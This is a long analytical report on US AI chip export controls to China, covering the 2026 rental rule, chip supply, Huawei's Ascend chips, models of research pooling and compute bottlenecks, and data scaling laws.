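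The terms for selling H200s to China reflect the same concern about scarcity. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *New AI Chip Export Policy*, an exporter must certify that the sales will not delay any American order for AI chips or use factory capacity needed for American customers. If exporters can truthfully certify this, the H200s come from spare capacity, and banning them would shrink world supply. If factories are full, no exporter could honestly certify it, because every H200 made for China would displace some other chip.

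Factories can't switch freely between products, either. Nvidia's H200 and B300 use related manufacturing processes and the same type of memory, so much of the capacity used for one could make the other. But Rubin, the chip American laboratories now want most, needs a newer process and newer memory, so cancelling H200s would do little to increase its supply.

Restrictions can take chips out of use altogether. No laboratory in either country can use the 600,000 H200s stored in Hong Kong. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so these chips equal 3% of all the AI compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025. American licences alone did not keep them in storage, since Beijing withheld its own permission.

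The supply of chips can grow over several years. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier. TSMC and the memory makers decide how many factories to build partly from the orders they expect. If China had been free to buy, these companies might have built more factories, and the world might have more chips by now. The argument that controls move chips rather than shrink the supply is therefore stronger for a rule's first year or two than for a decade of controls.

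### Who gets the chips instead

The rental rule directly tests whether controls shrink the supply of chips or move it, because it affected chips that were already running or close to delivery. Ronit Jain, head of the start-up Liquid Compute, told Bloomberg that data centres across Asia with Chinese customers had excess capacity and were trying to sell it in the United States. He didn't name the sellers or buyers. Sellers have also offered thousands of B300s for resale, according to Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China*. An executive at one marketplace, GPU Mart, linked the increase in listings to the new rule, but the reports don't confirm who bought the chips.

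Jain's index fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. That fits with new supply reaching other customers, though Jain said the price was already falling in October, before BIS announced the rule. Both marketplaces earn money from trade in chips, so their executives have an interest in drawing attention to that trade.

An American laboratory could use some of this capacity without moving any chips. It could rent servers in Malaysia to answer users' questions and keep its chips at home for research. Renting abroad would also help if it was short of power at home. Chips that haven't left the factory are easier to redirect. Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop shipping servers to four South-East Asian countries, according to the Financial Times, so it can now send those servers elsewhere.

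ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates that Chinese firms rent about 1.2 million H100-equivalents in clusters large enough for frontier training. The five leading American laboratories had about 6.1 million at the end of 2025, and would have about 24 million a year later if their compute quadrupled. If they then took over all the chips that Chinese firms rent and divided them in proportion to size, each would have 5% more compute, equivalent to about a week of progress. If OpenAI took all of them, it would gain about three weeks. The actual gain will be smaller, because the rule won't stop all renting and many of the chips will go to other businesses.

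### What chipmakers lose

Nvidia's recent sales to China were too small to affect its research budget much. Licensed sales brought in $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, about 2% of total revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Its profit that quarter was $65.3 billion.

Sales to data centres that rent to Chinese firms are much larger. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rental rule might cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue over the next year, or 10% to 14% of such revenue at the latest quarter's rate. Kress responded that other customers would buy the chips. She had reason to reassure investors, but her claim is consistent with the high rental prices. Nvidia would lose the revenue if supply caught up with demand, because it would then have no queue of buyers to replace those it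 lost.

Makers of chipmaking machines are more exposed. Chinese factories have been among their largest customers, and TSMC won't necessarily order more machines when those factories order fewer. If lower revenue led these companies to cut research, future chips would improve more slowly for everyone, including the leading laboratories. The lost progress would accumulate, and after enough years it would outweigh a one-off gain of a few weeks.

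### China's second chip industry

China is building its own supply of AI chips. Huawei designs the leading series, Ascend, and the Shanghai manufacturer SMIC makes most of its processors. Tom's Hardware compares the upcoming Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's Rubin.

| | Huawei Ascend 950DT | Nvidia Rubin R200 |
|---|---|---|
| Four-bit calculations a second | 2 quadrillion | 35 to 50 quadrillion |
| Memory | 144 gigabytes | 288 gigabytes |
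| Data read from memory each second | 4 terabytes | 19 to 22 terabytes |
| Data exchanged with other chips each second | 2 terabytes | 2.6 terabytes |

Nvidia's Rubin calculates at least 17 times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950DT and reads its memory about five times as fast. The 950DT scores about 8,000 on the performance measure used in US export rules, half the H100's score. At that level, China would need about 2.4 million 950DTs to replace the chips it rents.

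Huawei doesn't publish how many Ascend chips it sells, but 80,000 Hours forecasts that Chinese chips will provide about a third of China's compute at the end of 2027. The controls also limit Chinese production, since they cover chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory.

Some Chinese companies have also relied on foreign factories. Before November, a foundry or packaging company could itself certify that an advanced chip for a Chinese designer complied with the rules. The new rule ends this, and the Financial Times reports that TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers. TSMC could use any capacity this frees for other customers, but much of that capacity makes phone chips that BIS may later approve.

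In the meantime, China's engineers have to develop chipmaking machines, memory and software that already exist elsewhere, when they could have worked on unsolved problems. Dividing the market also leaves fewer sales to pay for each design, because designing a chip and perfecting the process for making it cost about the same however many chips are sold.

But the work could eventually add to world capacity. If TSMC and its suppliers expand as fast as they would have anyway, every chip that SMIC makes is an extra one. Chinese firms that now rent or smuggle Nvidia chips would need fewer of them, leaving more for others. Competition from Huawei could also make Nvidia lower its prices or improve its chips faster. For now Chinese chips are too weak to have much effect at the frontier, so the benefit depends on whether SMIC can close the gap without the machines it isn't allowed to buy.

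### How much the rental rule delays China

ChinaTalk modelled the delay after BIS published the rule. It estimates that rented chips made up about a fifth of China's total compute in November 2026, and a third of the compute that Chinese laboratories could use for frontier models. The share is higher for frontier work because data centres abroad group more of their chips into large clusters. These figures imply that China had about six million H100-equivalents in total, twice ChinaTalk's earlier count. China has added chips since that count, but the size of the gap also shows how uncertain the estimates are. ChinaTalk calls its new numbers illustrative.

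The model estimates how much later China would reach a given amount of frontier compute because of the rule. Frontier compute here means chips in clusters of more than 2,000, including chips rented abroad. By the end of 2028, each additional 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops adds a little over a month to the delay. If the relationship stays roughly linear, stopping half of all renting would delay China by five to six months.

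Most of that delay probably comes from chips that Chinese firms would have rented in the future. Ten points of today's rented compute is about 3% of China's frontier-usable total. If that total grew by a factor of 2.6 a year, the latest growth rate for world compute, China would replace the loss in about two weeks. The model's longer delay therefore depends on how much Chinese firms would have rented by 2028, or on slower growth in China's other sources of chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis had expected China's large cloud companies to double their overseas leasing by 2029.

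ChinaTalk says the rule's reach is the largest unknown and accounts for about half the spread in the results. Reach depends on which rentals the rule covers, how many licences BIS grants and how many firms evade the rule. BIS has given no criteria for its decisions. The rule also exempts chips that run only commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest content such as videos. DayOne, which runs the two largest data-centre sites in Johor, Malaysia, gets 69% of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. A broad reading of the exemption could leave much of that capacity outside the rule. For now, the rule also doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese firm could rent chips in Virginia.

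Evasion is also hard to prevent. The Commerce and Justice departments have confirmed a criminal investigation into whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips, diverted chips to China. ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the new rule firmly, but some firms changed their plans before it was published. The US company Oracle, for example, cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November.

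The model also doesn't estimate how ending self-certification at foundries will affect China's supply. It measures compute rather than capability, and ChinaTalk expects the gap in capability to be narrower, partly because Chinese laboratories learn from American models. Better methods would also offset some of the delay. If each year compute grows 2.6 times and methods become three times as efficient, a month's delay in compute delays capability by about two weeks. The model covers only China, so it doesn't count any gain to American laboratories from using the chips themselves.

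### How Chinese laboratories have responded

Reports of delayed releases appeared within two weeks of the rule. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters article in The Business Times based on anonymous sources, reports that Moonshot AI, which has released a major model every six months, expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Its most recent major model was Kimi K3 in July 2026, and one source estimated that Kimi K4 could slip to around the middle of 2027. The company is looking for chips to rent in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on theirs.

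Z.ai missed a planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters. The rule can explain little of that delay, since it took effect only on 19 November. One source partly blamed American laboratories' defences against distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's answers. The source said the rule could delay the model further, into the first quarter of 2027 or later. In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, the company says, performs as well as models three or four times its size. If that is true, GLM-5.4 is an example of a laboratory using better design to make up for a shortage of chips.

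A shortage of chips might encourage such improvements across China, and any that Chinese laboratories publish would also help American ones. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on H800s, weaker chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the first controls. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) looked for a wider pattern in software development and research papers.

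For software, they counted forks, the copies developers make of a project on the code-sharing site GitHub. They compared the weeks around four policy events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chipmaking, and the export rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. After these events, each project related to language models gained an average of 0.143 forks a week from developers classed as Chinese, or about one for every seven projects. The increase from developers classed as American was 0.012. They used other kinds of software as a comparison, to separate interest in language models from a general rise in Chinese activity.

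The study's main weakness is how it identified the developers' countries. It classed every fork up to hour 17 of the day as Chinese and every later one as American. GitHub's records use universal time, so the "Chinese" period would cover three-quarters of the day, including all of Europe's working hours and the morning in New York. Other events could also explain part of the increase. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024, within the five weeks the study covers after that month's export rule, which would have given developers good reason to copy code for language models even without the rule.

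Jin and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of AI papers for terms linked to saving compute, such as "quantization" and "memory footprint". China's count of these papers rose relative to America's after the 2022 controls, which they describe as a shift in China's "relative research emphasis". But they compared the number of these papers, not their share of each country's AI papers. Suppose each country publishes 1,000 AI papers a quarter, and 10% of them are about efficiency. If China's output rises to 2,000 and America's to 1,200 while the share stays at 10%, China will publish 80 more efficiency papers than America without any change in emphasis. Jin and colleagues also report that China's output of AI papers has grown to be the largest in the world. Their data include only two quarters before the baseline, too few to show whether the trend began before the controls.

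The study describes containment as "associated with" these changes and doesn't claim to prove causation. Its results are compatible with scarcity making Chinese research more efficient, but they can't separate that effect from the general growth of Chinese AI research and the worldwide interest in language models after 2022.

### Whether controls backfire

Critics argue that controls weaken the American position they are meant to protect. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China could help their Chinese competitors. Customers who can't rely on Nvidia have a reason to buy from Huawei and rewrite their software for its chips, which gives Huawei money and experience to improve the next generation. Jin and colleagues add that controls may encourage open models and a community of developers that depends less on American technology. If so,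 controls would give the United States a temporary lead in compute but also help create a stronger rival.

Allowing H200 sales to China gave some evidence against the idea that access to American chips weakens the country's drive for self-reliance. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* concludes that the sales helped Chinese companies in the short term but did not appear to change China's effort to replace American technology. Beijing's limits on H200 imports support that conclusion. Self-reliance was also a priority in China's five-year plan for 2016 to 2020, before the first broad chip controls.

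China had already lived with export controls for more than three years when the United States offered to sell it H200 chips, and it had reason to expect that a later administration might stop the sales. Its refusal suggests that lifting controls now would not undo its push for domestic chips, but doesn't show how hard it would have pushed if the controls had never existed.

Both sides agree that China wants its own chips, so much of the disagreement is about how soon those chips will be good enough. One source told Reuters that the compute available inside China couldn't make up for what Moonshot would lose abroad, which suggests that Chinese chips were not yet a full replacement in 2026. If Huawei needs many more years to get there, the controls will have limited China during a period when American models may advance a long way. If it needs only two or three, the delay will be brief, and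 American chipmakers may have permanently lost a large market.

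## Researchers: duplicated work, shared ideas and the need for compute

China has a large share of the world's AI researchers but a small share of its chips. Pooling its researchers with those of other countries may speed up frontier AI less than their numbers suggest, because researchers often repeat one another's work and need compute to find out which of their ideas are good.

### The research equation

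Economists often describe research with an equation that has two inputs, researchers and existing knowledge:

**new knowledge per year = constant × L^λ × A^φ**

L is the number of researchers and A is the stock of knowledge. For AI, A can stand for the efficiency of methods, so A doubles when a model needs half as much compute to reach the same capability.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures duplication. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries. If it is below 1, some of the extra researchers pursue ideas that others are already pursuing. At λ = 0.5, it takes four times as many researchers to double the rate of discovery.

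The exponent φ (phi) measures how much past discoveries help with new ones. Even if they help, progress in percentage terms can get harder. Dividing the equation by A gives the yearly growth rate of knowledge, which is the constant × L^λ × A^(φ − 1). If φ is below 1, this rate falls as A rises, unless the number of researchers also rises. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already made and cannot repeat. They removed duplicated text from training data, and they corrected the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

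Many earlier growth models in effect set φ at 1, so that a larger research force meant permanently faster growth. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialised economies contradicts this, and proposed a version with φ below 1, in which long-run growth depends on how fast the population grows and not on its size. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites later studies that estimate φ to be well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and others that find it below 1 for software and AI.

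### Dividing 100 researchers

Suppose 100 researchers work on AI and a border divides them into groups of 60 and 40, which start with the same knowledge. With λ = 0.5, a single group of all 100 would make discoveries at a rate of √100 = 10. How the border changes this rate depends on what passes between the two groups.

- **No sharing.** The larger group works at a rate of √60 = 7.7, or 0.77 of the pooled rate. The smaller group works at 0.63, and its discoveries don't help the larger one.
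- **Full sharing, with duplication across the whole field.** Researchers repeat work done on the other side as often as work done on their own. The combined rate is √(60 + 40) = 10, so the border costs nothing.
- **Full sharing, with duplication only inside each group.** The two groups never repeat each other's work. Their rates add up to √60 + √40 = 14.1, or 1.41 times the pooled rate.

The choice of λ changes these results but not their order.

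| Rate compared with pooling | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing (larger group) | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Full sharing, duplication across the field | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Full sharing, duplication only inside groups | 1.62 | 1.41 | 1.14 |

The same division of people can therefore slow research by a quarter or speed it up by two-fifths, depending on whether the groups share their results and where the duplication happens. Where the duplication happens matters more at λ = 0.5, and sharing matters more at λ = 0.8.

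The figure of 1.41 should be read with caution, because the same arithmetic implies that 100 researchers in 100 separate groups would make discoveries at ten times the pooled rate, which is implausible. People who never talk to each other will often duplicate work by trying the same obvious idea first. A pooled project could also split into two teams and get any benefit of separation without dividing researchers between countries.

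Secrecy between firms slows research in the same way as secrecy between countries. If five equal American laboratories share nothing, each works at √(1/5) ≈ 0.45 of the rate they would reach together. This is a larger loss than the 60/40 split between countries causes.

### Why the slowdown fades

If φ is below 1, a group that loses access to 40 of 100 researchers first slows to 0.77 of its former pace. Its pace then gradually recovers if its number of researchers keeps growing at the same percentage rate as before, because falling behind leaves it with more of the easier discoveries still to make. A permanent split therefore has a level effect, meaning that it permanently lowers the group's level of knowledge but not its long-run growth rate.

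To put numbers on this, suppose that φ is also 0.5 and that the number of researchers triples every year. Methods then become three times as efficient each year, the rate assumed in the compute estimates. Half of the slowdown disappears after about 18 months, and after five years the pace is back to 98% of what it would have been. The lasting shortfall in efficiency is

0.6^(λ / (1 − φ)) = 0.6

The group's methods are 60% as efficient as they would have been with all 100 researchers. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, this is a delay of 2.3 months by the formula for converting compute into months. If φ were exactly 1, the group would stay 23% slower for as long as the border lasted.

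The exponent λ / (1 − φ), the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles, is uncertain. Tadepalli lists published central estimates between 0.8 and 4, which give delays of about two to nine months. All of these figures are calculated as if no ideas crossed the border, but many do under the present division.

### Joining two countries' research

*Economic Integration and Endogenous Growth* (Rivera-Batiz and Romer, 1991) models two identical countries that open their borders in stages. In one version of the model, researchers need only existing ideas and their own skill. Trade in goods alone does not change long-run growth in this version. If ideas also cross the border, and the two countries have discovered different things, each researcher has twice as much knowledge to build on, and growth doubles even if the number of researchers stays the same.

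In the other version, research uses manufactured goods as equipment. Trade in goods alone then speeds up growth, because researchers can use equipment from both countries and inventors can sell to a larger market.

AI research has features of both versions. Researchers build on published methods, which still cross the border, but they need chips to test their ideas, and export controls restrict those. Sharing papers freely can't make up for missing equipment that the work depends on.

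The model overstates how much the frontier would gain today from joining the two countries. It assumes that they are equal and that their discoveries don't overlap, but American laboratories are ahead and already read what Chinese laboratories publish. The model also sets φ at 1, so joining the countries raises growth permanently. With φ below 1, it would raise the level of technology but not the long-run growth rate.

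### Separate teams and different approaches

Division can help if it leads people to try things that a single project would skip. Suppose a problem has two possible solutions, one with a 30% chance of working and the other with a 20% chance. A project that tries only the better one succeeds 30% of the time. If two projects each try a different solution, the chance that at least one works is 44%. If both choose the better one, the chance stays at 30% and one project has wasted its effort. A single project could try both, but its managers would have to spend money on the idea they thought was worse.

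Export controls may push Chinese laboratories towards ideas that save compute. *Archimedes's Shortform* (2025), written under a pseudonym on the forum LessWrong, suggested that this might even speed up global progress, because American laboratories can adopt what Chinese ones publish and concentrate on experiments and scale.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that compute for experiments is one of the main causes of algorithmic progress, perhaps the main one. He thought the change of direction was unlikely to make up for the lost compute. Archimedes said Greenblatt was probably right, but didn't know how to quantify the trade-off.

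Suppose a Chinese laboratory with plenty of chips would find 100 improvements, 40 of them new to American laboratories. If a chip shortage halved its output to 50, the share that was new would have to double from 40% to 80% to produce the same 40 new improvements. Some increase is plausible, since American laboratories have less reason to work on saving compute, but a doubling seems unlikely.

### Where the researchers are

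The best-known count of top AI researchers is the *Global AI Talent Tracker* from MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute. It covers researchers who had papers accepted at the NeurIPS conference in 2022, a group MacroPolo treats as roughly the top fifth of the field. It defines a researcher's origin as the country where they took their undergraduate degree.

| Researchers in the 2022 sample | United States | China |
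|---|---|---|
| Origin, top 20% | 18% | 47% |
| Workplace, top 20% | 42% | 28% |
| Workplace, top 2% | 57% | 12% |

Of the top-20% researchers who worked in either country, 60% were in the United States and 40% in China, the same split as in the example above. Among the very top researchers, the split was closer to 83/17. The data are four years old, and conference papers are a poor guide to who works at laboratories that have stopped publishing their best methods.

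Rogelberg reports Stanford's finding that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, including an 80% fall in the past year. More scholars still arrive than leave, so migration continues to increase their number, but much more slowly.

Most Chinese AI researchers already in the United States seem to stay. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment found that of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. This group arrived before the recent fall in migration, so its choices are weak evidence of what new graduates will do.

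Both governments have also made it harder for researchers to move between countries. In September 2025 the Trump administration introduced a $100,000 payment for new H-1B visa petitions for workers who are abroad. The H-1B is a common route into American jobs for skilled workers. A leading AI company can easily afford the payment for someone it wants, but many universities and start-ups can't. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States.

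China also depends less on American training than it once did. Rogelberg cites a 2025 report by the Hoover Institution and Stanford, which found that nearly all the people who wrote DeepSeek's five main papers had studied or trained in China. About a quarter had also studied at American institutions, and most of those had returned to China.

Where researchers work affects frontier progress partly because it affects how much compute they can use. If the United States has 60% of the two countries' top researchers and 72% of the world's AI compute, while China has 40% of the researchers and 10% of the compute, the United States has nearly five times as much compute per top researcher. This average is crude because much of the compute runs commercial services, but it suggests that a researcher who would have moved to the United States and now stays in China can test far fewer ideas.

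### Why researchers need chips

AI researchers can rarely work out on paper whether a new method is better, so they train models with and without it and compare the results. Final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

Suppose 60 researchers have enough compute for 600 experiments a month, or ten each. If 40 more join without adding compute, each researcher gets six. The newcomers are still useful because the team can choose its 600 experiments from a longer list of ideas, but it tests no more ideas than before.

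Small experiments use less compute, but some methods show their value only in large models. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes this dependence on scale as a central issue in the debate over how far research could speed up without more compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that a few such methods may account for much of the measured gain in efficiency.

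Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that better pre-training methods make small models 1.5 times as efficient each year and frontier models 2.5 times as efficient. Over three years, those gains compound to 3.4 times at small scale and nearly 16 times at the frontier. A laboratory without enough chips for large runs would get less from the same ideas, and might discard some of the best ones because they failed in small tests.

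Chips are of limited use without good researchers. Greenblatt guessed in 2025 that weaker staff, and perhaps weaker management, were holding Meta back substantially, although it had plenty of compute.

### How far one can replace the other

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, replaced L in the research equation with a measure of research effort that combines researchers and research compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. If σ is above 1, researchers and compute can largely replace each other. If σ is 0, research needs them in fixed proportions, so more of one is useless without more of the other.

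They estimated σ from the choices that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that time. If firms respond by using far more compute per employee, that suggests compute can replace some of the employees' work.

When Whitfill and Wu measured compute as the number of calculations, they estimated σ = 2.58, which makes researchers and compute good substitutes. But models grew over the decade, so an experiment close to the size of the best model required much more compute. When they instead counted how many such experiments a firm could run, they got −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which on this measure would mean that researchers can't replace experiments at all.

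The data are too weak to settle which is right. There are only 27 observations, each for one firm in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. The number of large experiments a firm could run therefore never changes in their data, so the data can't show how firms respond when it does. The estimate of 2.58 also fell to 0.89, on the other side of the dividing line, when they calculated the price of compute differently.

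Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier findings inconclusive. They suggest that laboratories could randomly vary how much staff and compute each team gets and measure what each achieves. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The answer matters less for pooling than for other questions. The table shows how much research effort increases when the number of researchers grows and compute stays the same, assuming that the two start with equal weight. Adding 40 researchers to a group of 60 increases their number by 67%.

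| σ | 67% more researchers | 10 times as many | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.32 | 4.6 | no limit |
| 1 | 1.29 | 3.2 | no limit |
| 0.83 | 1.28 | 2.8 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The value of 0.83 comes from Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which uses it to illustrate how a shortage of compute could cap progress at about 30 times today's pace. The top three rows are almost identical for a 67% increase in the number of researchers. They diverge only when that number grows many times over, as it might if AI systems did the research.

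The bottom row is the exception, but it is hard to believe if the input is raw compute. Since 2012, the compute available for AI experiments has grown roughly a hundred-millionfold, while the human effort going into frontier AI has grown perhaps a thousandfold or ten-thousandfold. If research needed the two in fixed proportions, most of the added compute would have been useless. This objection is weaker if the input is the number of large experiments, because those experiments grew along with the models, so their number rose less than raw compute did.

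### What a fivefold cut in compute would do

Greenblatt estimates that if a laboratory kept the same researchers but lost four-fifths of its compute, the pace of its algorithmic progress would roughly halve. He assumes that progress is proportional to the square root of compute, which gives a slowdown of √5 ≈ 2.2 times. A survey behind the AI 2027 scenario implies an exponent of 0.43 instead of 0.5, which gives a slowdown of 2.0 times.

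The exponent on compute in research could also be higher. A summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* puts it at about two-thirds, which would turn a fivefold cut in compute into a threefold slowdown. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a laboratory spends its money efficiently, each input's exponent equals its share of the budget. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models, which would leave compute with a share, and therefore an exponent, of up to two-thirds.

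A fivefold cut is close to the difference in compute per researcher between China and the United States. By these estimates, Chinese researchers might progress two to three times as fast if they had as much compute per head as US researchers.

The same method gives a rough estimate of the value of pooling. Greenblatt takes the square root of labour's contribution twice, once because compute also matters and once because researchers who work in parallel duplicate effort. This gives researchers an exponent of 0.25 and compute an exponent of 0.5. Suppose one project already had all the American researchers and chips but received no Chinese ideas.

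| What joins the American project | Calculation | Speed of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| China's researchers | 1.67^0.25 | 14% faster |
| China's chips | 1.14^0.5 | 7% faster |
| Both | 1.14 × 1.07 | 21% faster |

With φ = 0.5, a research effort that is 21% more productive eventually puts the frontier 1.7 months ahead. American laboratories probably have much of this gain already, because they read Chinese papers and study Chinese open-weight models. Larger training runs would add the two and a half weeks calculated earlier. China's researchers would add more than its chips would, but their contribution would depend on the American chips they used.

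### When AI systems do the research

AI systems increasingly write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results. Each copy of a model needs chips to run on, so a laboratory that loses compute increasingly loses AI researchers as well as experiments. Greenblatt calculates that having a fifth of the compute would make fully automated research about 3.3 times slower, which he rounds up to 3.5, compared with about 2 times slower when humans do the research.

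Full automation would also cut the total gain from pooling by half, from 21% to about 10%. Human researchers would no longer affect the result, so the gain would come only from adding China's chips to all the American ones. Those chips would contribute more to research speed than before, because the exponent on compute would rise from 0.5 to 0.75.

However, human talent loses its value unevenly as AI automates research. Tadepalli models research as a set of tasks that are all necessary. When AI can do only some of them, people spend their time on the rest, and those tasks limit total output. Suppose AI systems supply ten times as much labour as the human researchers and σ between the tasks is 0.61, Tadepalli's baseline. If AI can do half of the tasks, hiring 10% more people still raises research output by about 8%. If it can do 90% of them, the same hiring raises output by only about 1%.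 These figures leave out compute for experiments, and including it would reduce both.

Outsiders can't easily measure how far automation has gone. In reports collected by Cunningham and colleagues, technical workers said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic staff using Claude Mythos Preview put the figure at about four. These are personal impressions and may overstate the effect on research as a whole. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running internal coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. It didn't publish the share itself, but such rapid growth suggests that AI labour has started to compete with experiments for chips.

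As automation advances, visa costs and travel limits would matter less to the frontier, because a laboratory could run more copies of a model in place of the person it couldn't hire. Chip restrictions would matter more. A laboratory in China would lose more from them, and one that obtained the diverted chips would gain more.

Automation could also change whether the effect of division fades. The level effect depends on the supply of researchers growing at the same rate with or without the border. If AI systems do the research, that supply depends on how good the methods already are, so a project that falls behind also has less AI labour to help it recover. Under some conditions, better methods would add enough AI labour to keep speeding up progress even without more chips or staff.

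Whether those conditions hold is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, for them to hold, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents launched, though this figure has been rising. Tadepalli finds that the conditions hold in 49% of simulations, but warns against reading this as a probability because the data are so poor. Neither calculation rules out a shortage of compute for experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's model, if researchers and experiments can't replace each other, the acceleration stops unless φ is above 1.

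If progress did sustain itself, even a small difference in research speed would add up. A project that was 10% faster at every level of knowledge would do in ten months what its rival did in eleven. Its lead would be one month after ten months and two after twenty, and would keep growing for as long as the acceleration lasted.

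## Data: what is common to both countries and what is not

Data, unlike chips, is non-rival, meaning that one laboratory can use it without leaving less for others. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) lists this among data's distinctive properties. Pooling data would therefore help the leading laboratory only if it added data that the laboratory can't already copy, buy or make.

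| Data | Who can train on it | What limits access |
|---|---|---|
| Public web text and published code | Laboratories in both countries | Very little |
| Conversations with users | The company that runs the service | Ownership and privacy law |
| Company records | The owner and its customers | Ownership, secrecy and export rules |
| Licensed archives | Anyone who gets a licence | Price and contract terms |
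| Expert-written examples | Anyone who buys or commissions them | Price and exclusive contracts |
| Reinforcement-learning environments | Anyone who buys or builds them | Price and exclusive contracts |

Most of these limits separate companies as much as countries. Google, for example, can train its Gemini models on data from YouTube, which its American rivals don't own.

### What more text would gain

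A model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The standard law for this error, described in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), has three terms:

**L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b**

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. E is the error that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict language perfectly. The second term is the error from too small a model, and the third from too little text.

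DeepMind published the best-known constants in 2022: E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. It fitted them to models with at most about 16 billion parameters, so they are only a rough guide at today's scale.

Training a model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ calculations. That is six times as many as the largest Chinese runs, which ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) puts at about 2 × 10²⁵.

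- with 20 trillion tokens, L = 1.69 + 0.034 + 0.077 = 1.801
- with 40 trillion tokens, L = 1.69 + 0.034 + 0.064 = 1.788

Doubling the training text lowers the loss by 0.014, or 0.8%. The probability the model typically gives the correct next token rises from 16.5% to 16.7%. Researchers at Epoch AI refitted the scaling law to DeepMind's results in 2024, and with their constants the loss falls by only 0.006.

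Training on twice as much text also takes twice as much compute. A laboratory without new text could spend that compute on reading its own 20 trillion tokens a second time, so the benefit of pooling is only what new text adds beyond that. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) gives a formula for the value of repeated text:

**effective data = U × (1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ) / δ**

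A 2023 study summarised in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) found that a model can read the same text about four times with almost no loss of value. Further readings bring worthwhile gains until about the 16th, and no gains after about the 40th.

A δ of 6% roughly matches that pattern. Training twice on 20 trillion tokens is then worth as much as training once on 38.8 trillion fresh ones, so the laboratory gets 96% of the gain from doubling its text without any new text. New text is worth more to a laboratory that already repeats its data many times. A laboratory that trains on everything ten times would get 15% more effective data for the same compute if it doubled its unique text and trained on it five times.

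The three-term law becomes unreliable when models are trained on repeated data. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a law in which the effects of model size and data depend on each other fits much better. The paper also tested a training method that randomly masks part of the text, and estimated that it helped as much as having 30% more unique data. Any laboratory can copy that method from the paper.

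### From text to tasks

Additional text also matters less now because post-training takes a growing share of compute. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) attributes recent major gains in capability to more compute for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training reinforces the strategies that scored well. The attempts take place in an environment, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program.

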